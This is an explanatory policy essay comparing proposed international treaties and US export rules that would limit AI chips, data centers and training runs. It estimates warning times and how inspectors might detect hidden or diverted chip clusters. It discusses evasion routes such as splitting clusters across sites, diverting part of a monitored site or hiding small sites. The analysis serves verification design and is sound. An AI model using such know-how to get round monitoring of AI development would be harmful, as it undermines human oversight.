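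Under MIRI's treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, which is a very low limit. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an annotated version of the treaty that explains the number. One reason is that it supports the treaty's limit on training, since a person with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount. Another is that it would affect few individuals, because 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. According to the notes, inspectors may have difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips, and even a limit of 16 may turn out to be too high.

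Owners would keep their property under this plan. The owner of a large data center could leave it where it is if they accepted inspectors and did only permitted work, such as running old models. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments would also have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to prevent anyone from assembling an illegal cluster from loose chips.

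*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* accepts that a limit of about eight chips per person would be a real loss. It argues that if the limit is too low, a few people cannot do interesting projects, whereas "erring too high means everyone dies". The argument depends on how likely it is that a cluster of, for example, 500 chips could lead to catastrophe. Readers who think the chance is negligible will see mostly downsides.

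*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would instead cap a cluster's speed, measured in FLOP per second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and require a license from 10¹⁷. The thresholds in *Keep the Future Human* are ten times higher, at 10²⁰ and 10¹⁸. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the bans would apply above about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s respectively. Both numbers double if regulators count 16-bit operations. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is hundreds or thousands of times stricter than these bans.

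### The American rule on rented chips

No government caps the number of chips a company may hold, but the United States requires a license to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, confirmed in 2026 guidance that this applies to shipments anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In January 2026, however, BIS loosened its policy on exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. It stopped presuming that it would refuse them and began to judge applications case by case, subject to conditions, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing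 Commodities* (2026) explains.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. To limit this, BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires an exporter to get a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data center that will give a company from one of these countries "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. ChinaTalk puts this at about 760 H100s.

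Under the rule, BIS adds up the computing at linked data centers, so an operator cannot split a large cluster across sites to stay below the threshold. If a data center begins renting to such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must then obtain a license. Data centers that already had such customers and want to keep serving them must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or face future export restrictions. Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, and if an operator refuses to answer, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

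According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not ban American chips. BIS decides applications case by case and has published no fixed criteria. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

ChinaTalk's analysts regard the rule as a landmark but doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce it. It does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese firm can still rent chips in Virginia. The exemption for recommender systems may also be large. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the rented chips, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chips also leak through intermediaries. American authorities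 are criminally investigating Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

The analysts estimate that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of all their AI computing, and about a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models. They expect that, by the end of 2028, Chinese developers would reach a given level of frontier computing a little over a month later for every 10 percent of the rented computing that the rule actually stops. If that holds across the range, stopping half of it would delay them by about half a year. The analysts call their figures illustrative. In Gan's model of two rival countries, the rule would lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up. The rule would not warn anyone of a dangerous model, and BIS's stated purpose for it is to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from using American computing power.

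### Building the data center

Outsiders can follow the construction of a large data center better than any other step. Epoch AI dates the start from the first land clearing or building work it finds in satellite images or local permits, and the opening from the first sign of a live electrical load. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the gigawatt-scale sites on Epoch's map take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (updated November 2026), the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from first concept to opening at 18 to 30 months.

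Getting power to a data center often takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) estimates that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the wait for power averages four years nationally. Money is another constraint, and another clue for outsiders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power, and few organizations can raise that much without anyone noticing.

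The FAS report lists the construction stages that an analyst can track from above. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up steel frames, add roofs and outer walls, and install cooling units and electrical substations. Before the building is enclosed, the layout of the foundations can show how many rows of equipment it will hold.

The report follows one site through these stages, a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Satellite images from May 3, 2024 showed two fenced construction yards there, more than five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project, though little in the images suggested a data center yet. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of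 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

The images showed that Khazna was not as far along as it claimed. Satellites are less help when a government is hiding a site. According to the same report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and work best for sites of 50 to 100 megawatts and above. They also show little of what happens once a building is finished. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts can hardly tell from above how many chips a building contains, what type they are, or how much power they use.

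xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a well-known exception to the claim that construction is slow. xAI says that others told it to expect 24 months and that it finished in 122 days. This matches the four months mentioned earlier as the fastest time to date, and BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation, repeats the 122-day figure. xAI could move so fast partly because it used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to clear land or put up a roof. Four months is therefore the time to convert a large building. A conversion is also harder for outsiders to detect than fast construction on an empty site, because it skips the most visible stages. Epoch normally assumes 150 days between completing a data center's roof and starting operation, which is longer than the whole Colossus project took.

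Colossus was visible in other ways. xAI ran part of the site on its own gas turbines, and in April 2025 a photograph taken from a chartered plane showed 35 of them, though the permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Epoch used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. An outsider who knew where to look could learn roughly how large the site was, but by the time of the photograph the site had been running for months. A developer in a hurry can also use turbines like these instead of waiting four years for a full grid connection.

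None of the four proposals would ban data-center construction as such. MIRI's treaty might even require more of it, because monitored sites would need room for the chips that smaller owners had to hand over. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, the advocacy group behind *A Narrow Path*, rejects an American ban on new data centers. It argues that such a ban would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence and that the United States would be disarming alone. ControlAI prefers a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, built on conditional agreements so that no country has to stop alone. MIRI also sees limits to acting alone, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused.

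Texas has paused grid approvals for data centers, for reasons related to its electricity grid rather than AI. The pause could still delay a project that needs the grid, but a developer that generates its own power might be able to go ahead.

### Training the model

A large training run takes weeks to months. Outsiders can hardly tell it from ordinary inference, and the only visible activity at the site may be cars in the parking lot. MIRI therefore wants inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. This would be unnecessary if chips could reliably report their own use. The notes to the treaty quote an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by a state, and report no known significant progress in the year after that estimate.

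Of the four proposals, MIRI's sets the lowest threshold for a ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both use 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

MIRI argues for a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Better algorithms and data also mean that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. MIRI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both just above the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones of that size.

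In Article IV, the training clause of the agreement on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each party agrees to ban "any training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP" (10²⁴). For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must notify an international agency before training starts, hand over the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend the period as often as it likes and the government can appeal. The agency can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² need no permission.

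Article IV also lets a council of member states permit larger runs by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In MIRI's paper, the council begins with just the United States and China. These exceptions would mean the ban stops less harmless activity, but each would also give developers a lawful purpose to cite for a large run, as the Soviet Union cited the exemption for space tracking to justify its Krasnoyarsk radar.

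Al Ramiah and colleagues think tests for dangerous abilities cannot be the main trigger for restrictions, because a test covers only the failures its designers thought of. They favor limits on computing because it can be counted, already appears in law, and allows governments to act before a dangerous ability emerges. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example, drawn from existing proposals, of a first ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. However, Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists that figure as the threshold for the Pause Button's ban in the comparison he wrote with Barten.

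The two proposals with the highest limit would also require licenses below it, starting at 10²⁵ FLOP. Both mainly aim to block AI far beyond today's. ControlAI argues that the worst risks come from developing superintelligence, and that policies will fail unless they target it directly. Miotti had earlier helped draft *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, whose main provision was also a ban on developing AI above a set amount of computing. Aguirre is concerned with systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence, which could replace people entirely and might work hundreds of times faster. This is probably why he would limit how fast models run as well as the size of training runs.

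Aguirre would have the United States act first. In his example, the administration would ask all companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to "cease and desist" from new runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would press other countries to do the same and warn that the American pause might end if they refused. Licensing would follow within about a year. Later, he would build the limits into the hardware. Keep the Future Human describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which caps the size of a cluster, and chips that stop after a set amount of work unless a regulator renews their permission.

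A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped little so far. If the computing used for the most powerful models keeps doubling every six months from its 2024 level of about 10²⁵ FLOP, leading developers would reach the limit in 2027. A government could adopt this ban more easily than MIRI's, since no company would have to give up a product. Whether it would come in time depends on how dangerous a model below 10²⁷ FLOP could be, which MIRI argues nobody knows.

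The European Union already uses one of these numbers to decide which models need extra safeguards. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may still train and sell the model. The Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend this flexibility because better algorithms will make any fixed number out of date.

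### Post-training and research

Post-training is harder to notice than initial training because a developer can do it in a small part of a data center that is otherwise serving customers. Of the four proposals, only MIRI's treaty sets a numerical limit on it, a ban above 10²³ FLOP. Even that would be hard to enforce against someone with a small private cluster, because 16 H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, could do 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks at the speed assumed in the treaty's notes. *A Narrow Path* sets no number and would instead require a license for changes that make a model more capable. This comes closer to the actual danger, but someone would have to judge the effect of each change, and the developer would know far more about it than the regulator.

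Finding a new algorithm can take a week or years, and may need only a few people and modest equipment. Outsiders can read what researchers publish and notice where they work, but they can't see ideas a company keeps secret. MIRI would still ban research that advances toward superintelligence or could undermine inspections because, it argues, better algorithms would otherwise keep making models more capable under any limit on training. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblower protections. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work, and both are from MIRI.

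The 1946 consultants made a similar choice when they counted research on atomic explosives as dangerous. But they would have let an international agency do that research, so that the inspectors would keep up with the science. MIRI's ban would stop much of the equivalent AI research, and inspectors who cannot study new methods may not recognize one in use. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reluctantly supports a research ban, arguing that building AI will not always require enormous computing power and that limits on chips will then no longer be enough.

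Neither the EU's presumption nor the American chip rules limit research on algorithms. A November 2026 rule formally removed a US control on a late step in AI development, the export of advanced models' weights. That control was part of a wider set of rules from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced.

### The steps compared

The table lists the steps in order, with the rules in force in late 2026. Caps on cluster speed are in FLOP per second.

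| Step | How long it takes | What outsiders can see | Proposed ban | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Years to build a plant; existing plants produce all the time | A handful of known plants and suppliers | Caps on output (MIRI; Al Ramiah and colleagues) | US licenses for memory, chip-making equipment and chips made for unapproved designers |
| Chip accumulation | No minimum; depends on deliveries | The owners of most chips, but the location of far fewer | More than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites (MIRI); clusters above 10¹⁹ (*A Narrow Path*) or 10²⁰ (Aguirre) | US licenses for sales to Chinese companies and for data centers abroad that rent them more than about 760 H100s |
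| Data-center construction | Usually 18–30 months; about 4 months in an existing building | Land clearing, roofs, cooling units, substations | None of the four bans it | Texas pause on grid approvals, for grid reasons |
| Large training run | Weeks to months | Almost nothing without access to the site | Above 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI), 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) or 10²⁷ (*A Narrow Path*; Aguirre) | EU duties above 10²⁵ FLOP |
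| Post-training | Usually less than the first training | Almost nothing without access to the site | Above 10²³ FLOP (MIRI); license for changes that add ability (*A Narrow Path*) | No specific limit in the US or EU rules above |
| Algorithm research | Unpredictable | Publications and where researchers work | Research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines inspections (MIRI) | No limit in the US or EU rules above |

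## How much warning would each ban buy?

How much warning a training ban gives depends mainly on how many chips the offender already has, because a larger cluster finishes a run of a given size sooner. The same limit can leave other governments two years to act against an offender with 16 chips and three hours against one with 100,000. Harm time includes at least the run itself, so the calculation starts with the length of the run.

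### How long a banned run takes

At its peak, an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. In a real run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. If half of the peak speed is useful, each chip contributes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and

run time in seconds = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

For 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 chips, this gives 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or just under two years. MIRI's treaty notes on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* use the same two assumptions and get the same answer. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and for the training limits in the published proposals: 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI), 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) and 10²⁷ (*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre).

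| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

These times assume that a cluster with ten times as many chips works ten times as fast, that no chips break down, and that the run succeeds on the first attempt. MIRI's notes call the 50 percent figure realistic but optimistic. The assumptions are most optimistic in the bottom rows, because keeping a million chips working in step is hard. A small cluster may not have enough memory to train a very large model at all.

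Clusters as large as those in the bottom rows exist. Epoch AI dates the first site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2024 and the first with 300,000 to June 2025, and estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site had between 1.3 and 1.6 million by November 2026. The owner of such a site could finish a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of that much compute at only around a million dollars.

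### Why the cap on chips does most of the work

If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets companies keep their chips and otherwise use them as they like, an offender with 100,000 chips could reach that limit in three hours. Even if inspectors raised the alarm at once, no group of governments could agree on a response in that time. If the treaty also forbids anyone to hold more than 16 chips together outside monitored sites, an offender must either stay within the cap and train for two years or break the cap first, which gives inspectors something to look for before training starts.

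The same formula gives the largest unmonitored cluster that would still leave time to intervene. If other governments need 180 days to find a hidden cluster and 14 days to stop it, a training run must last longer than 194 days for them to stop it in time. The largest cluster that would take that long has about 60 chips if a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP, 600 chips if it takes 10²⁵, and 60,000 chips if it takes 10²⁷. Halving the time needed to find and stop a cluster doubles all three numbers, so good inspectors would make a looser cap possible.

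Three of the published proposals pair a training limit with a cap on computing speed, and the time a run would take to reach the limit varies widely. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored would take two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* caps speed at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, so a run would take more than six years to reach its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre sets the same limit but allows the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, so a run would take about seven and a half months. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues set no cap on speed. They rely on inspectors and on chips that stop working without a renewed license, so an owner who defeated those controls at a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours.

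A cap is less useful if separate clusters can work as one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several distant sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Developers have little reason to do this while large runs are legal, but a ban would give them one. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would at most match the 10,000-chip row. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

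### Chips that already exist

A freeze on new data centers or new chips would not affect the roughly 20 million frontier chips that already exist. Their combined computing power matters more than their number. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that rate applies to the whole stock, the total will be close to 40 million H100-equivalents by January 2027.

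The estimates are rough. For most chips, the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range is about twice the bottom. Epoch's count also includes chips that have been delivered but not yet installed, and chips that have since been retired. These uncertainties make little difference to the argument. All 15 million chips working together would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a day. Nobody could connect that many, but 1 percent of them would need only 77 days.

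The chips are also spread among many owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a rule for those three companies would miss most of the stock. The stock is more concentrated by country, with 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An agreement between those two governments would leave out about 18 percent, or roughly 2.7 million of January's 15 million H100-equivalents. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

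China's smaller share is still large compared with the limits under discussion. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. If Colossus 2 has 1.3 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, as the trend suggests, Horinger has around 100,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a day.

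A freeze would still stop harm time from getting shorter. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Together, those chips could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days.

Without a freeze, the time a follower needs to catch up in secret keeps shrinking, as in Gan's model. After 18.9 months in that model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If computing capacity doubles every three months instead of every six, this happens after 10.9 months. Warning time probably shrinks more slowly than in the model, since doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, and Epoch measured 2.6-fold growth. Without new chips, this cause of shrinking warning would go away,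 but the leader would still have to worry about the chips its rival already owned. Gan finds that a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, not 12, if it had as many chips as the leader.

### Open breakout: switching declared chips to a banned run

In an open breakout, the owner of declared chips switches them from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, to a banned run. Iran could have done something similar with its declared centrifuges. Inspectors already know where the site is, so detection time is how long they need to notice that the work has changed and be sure of it.

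Electricity use may reveal the change. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that checks five-minute windows of a site's power draw for training that the operator is trying to hide. Against most methods of concealment, the program detected training in at least three quarters of the windows. A day contains 288 windows, so the program would almost certainly catch an operator using one of these methods within a day. For the runs that were hardest to detect, it flagged windows at only several times its 1 percent false-alarm rate, so it would catch them eventually but might take much longer.

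The researchers tried four of the methods on a single Nvidia A100 chip and did not run the other four on hardware, so the result needs a test at a working data center. The program also flags some ordinary work that resembles training. Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic in 2024, when they thought measurements such as power consumption would probably not be enough to classify a chip's work if a government was trying to deceive inspectors. The calculation here uses one day for the alarm and two more for inspectors on site to confirm it.

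Response time depends on what the treaty has already settled. If governments must first agree on what to do, a response within 14 days would be quick. If inspectors may shut the site down themselves, they could cut the power within a day. Using 100,000 chips, training a dangerous model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP would last 28 hours and both responses would come too late, but if such a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, training would last 116 days and both would be in time.

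An owner could also divert a small part of the site to a banned run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours are left over for such a run. At the speed assumed here, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. If inspectors cannot explain 1 percent of the work at a site with a million chips, the owner could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 chips and finish the run in 12 days. Measurement errors at a large reprocessing plant could hide diverted plutonium in the same way.

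Changing how chips are wired together could give inspectors more time. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the data that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. One group alone would take 90 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and two and a half years to reach 10²⁵. A site that could have broken out in a day would first have to be rewired, and inspectors can spot rewiring more easily than they can tell what a program is doing. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the chips.

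### Secret breakout: a hidden site

In a secret breakout, the offender uses chips that other governments don't know about. Harm time depends on whether the offender already has these chips. A government that hid 10,000 chips before the treaty began can start training on the first day. A government with no hidden chips must first buy some and find somewhere to put them, and every month this takes adds to harm time.

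The estimates below assume 90 days to buy the chips and 120 days to convert an existing building, about as long as xAI took for Colossus. They also assume that detection takes 180 days from the first forbidden step, a placeholder because nobody has tested how quickly inspectors would find such a site. In its notes, MIRI expects governments to locate large data centers in days or weeks, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates treat harm as irreversible once the training run ends, because the offender can then copy the finished model elsewhere.

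| Case | Detection + response (days) | Margin if danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP (days) | Margin if danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open breakout, 100,000 declared chips, governments must agree | 3 + 14 | 1 − 17 = −16 | 116 − 17 = 99 |
| Open breakout, same site, inspectors may cut the power | 3 + 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 116 − 4 = 112 |
| Secret breakout, 10,000 chips hidden before the treaty | 180 + 14 | 12 − 194 = −182 | 1,157 − 194 = 963 |
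| Secret breakout, 10,000 chips bought and installed after the treaty | 180 + 14 | 222 − 194 = 28 | 1,367 − 194 = 1,173 |

If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP, other governments have time to act only when the offender starts without chips, and then only four weeks. They would have no time if detection took a month longer. If the offender spent 18 months building on empty land instead of converting a building, other governments would have about 15 months. Bans on buying chips or building sites therefore give far more warning than a ban on training, but only against an offender that still has to take those steps.

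The margins in the right-hand column are large because 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. With 100,000 hidden chips, the run would take 116 days and the margin would fall to −78 days, even at this higher level of danger. Finding a hidden site in 180 days is therefore fast enough for the smaller cluster but too slow for the larger one.

### What the calculation leaves out

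Several things would make harm time longer. Runs fail, chips break down, and a developer may need several attempts before a model works well. If it needed four full-length runs, a breakout would take four times as long. The finished model would then need post-training and testing. The computing for this can be quick, since 10,000 chips would reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in less than three hours, but people also have to prepare the data, judge the results and correct mistakes. Some kinds of harm would also require running many copies of the model at once. This is an obstacle for an offender with a small cluster, but less so for one with 100,000 chips, which can run the model on the hardware that trained it.

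Other factors would shorten the warning. An offender can do much of the preparation legally before the banned run begins. The IAEA's conversion times similarly assume that a state has already rehearsed with substitute materials. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer could get approval for runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP and learn from them. It could also start from a model that predates the agreement. Newer chips are faster, so about 43,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips can do the work of 100,000 H100s in a smaller building. Better algorithms shorten every time in the first table, because training a model to the same ability then takes fewer FLOP.

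The times in the first table are probably close for an experienced developer that had prepared carefully, but they are likely to be much too short for a government building its first large model. A treaty meant to give dependable warning has to plan for the experienced developer.

### Nobody knows where danger begins

Whether the margins are positive or negative depends on how many FLOP a dangerous model takes, which nobody knows. MIRI explains why this is hard to predict. Developers' "scaling laws" estimate from small experiments how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they don't show whether it could, for example, do AI research without help. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

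MIRI accepts that a training run's FLOP total is only a rough guide to danger. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". It therefore proposes a limit well below today's most advanced models, even though it does not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

MIRI also admits that its limits are a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP, the level below which runs go unmonitored, would not be enough even with methods that researchers later discover illegally.

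One reader of the online version of MIRI's essay pointed out that the limit is far below existing legal thresholds (10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53) and that policymakers may therefore dismiss it. The reader thought governments chose those thresholds because they were politically feasible, not because they were safe, and MIRI agreed in its reply. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with just 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can do in 28 hours. Nobody could enforce a ban at that level, so this reader thought a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

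The fog comparison is persuasive about which way to err, but it leaves out the downside of braking. MIRI says that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Caution is also harder to enforce if danger begins at a lower level of compute. With 194 days to find and stop a hidden cluster, a cap of 60,000 chips is enough if danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, and in that case MIRI's cap of 16 is thousands of times stricter than necessary. If danger begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cap of 16 leaves well over a year to spare. At 10²³ FLOP it is too loose, since 16 chips would finish the run in 72 days, and at 10²² FLOP a single chip would need less than four months.

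## Could a hidden chip cluster be found in time?

The estimates for a secret breakout assumed that inspectors would find a hidden site within 180 days. No treaty on AI chips is in force, so there is no record of how long such a search takes or how often it fails. The closest evidence on missed breaches comes from American export controls on advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips were never publicly reported.

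The United States enforces its export controls without inspectors in Chinese data centers, and China has no duty to help. A treaty that China had signed could change both. But even the low end of Epoch's range would fill 29 clusters of 10,000 chips, so relying on sales records alone would leave a large gap.

### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. Inspectors must therefore keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find the chips that were outside the system from the start.

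Koopmanschap and Barten expect the methods already proposed to be enough for chips in monitored sites. Inspectors would have physical access, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also re-run some of the declared work to check the results. If they still had doubts, the operator could switch the chips off. A lower limit doesn't weaken these methods, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but it costs more because it brings more owners under the rules.

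New chips are also manageable to track, because almost all come from the same few factories. Inspectors would follow each chip through testing and packaging until someone installed it at a monitored site. Stealing enough chips is easier if a violation takes only a small cluster, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular size at which tracking stops working.

Finding hidden chips gets harder as the limit falls, because a smaller site gives off fewer signs and many more ordinary buildings look like it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks do. They also think the whole system depends on this search, since inspectors who can't find hidden sites can monitor only the chips that owners choose to show them.

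The search for hidden chips is finite, at least in principle. If inspectors track every chip made after the treaty begins, nobody can add to a hidden stock, and the inspectors only have to find chips that already existed.

Treaty designers have given less attention to finding hidden sites than to controlling known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and two of them, the Pause Button paper and Aguirre's essay, contain several measures for controlling chips that inspectors already know about but none for finding hidden sites.

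### What shows from the air

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and large data centers remove that heat with equipment that stands outside the building or on the roof. The amount and type of equipment depend on the size of the site.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The chips fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, but cooling them takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

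Operators can cool a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also stand on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside of the building and need permission to enter the country's airspace.

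The table sets these signs beside the time each site would need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, at the speed assumed earlier.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 116 days |
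| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Commercial buildings of all kinds | 3.2 years |

Smaller clusters are harder to detect, but they also take longer to finish a run. Inspectors might have years to find a cluster of 100 chips, while a cluster of 10,000 could finish its run within two weeks. The most dangerous hidden site is usually the largest one that inspectors could miss, so a great deal depends on the detection floor, which is the facility size below which inspectors can no longer reliably find hidden AI chips.

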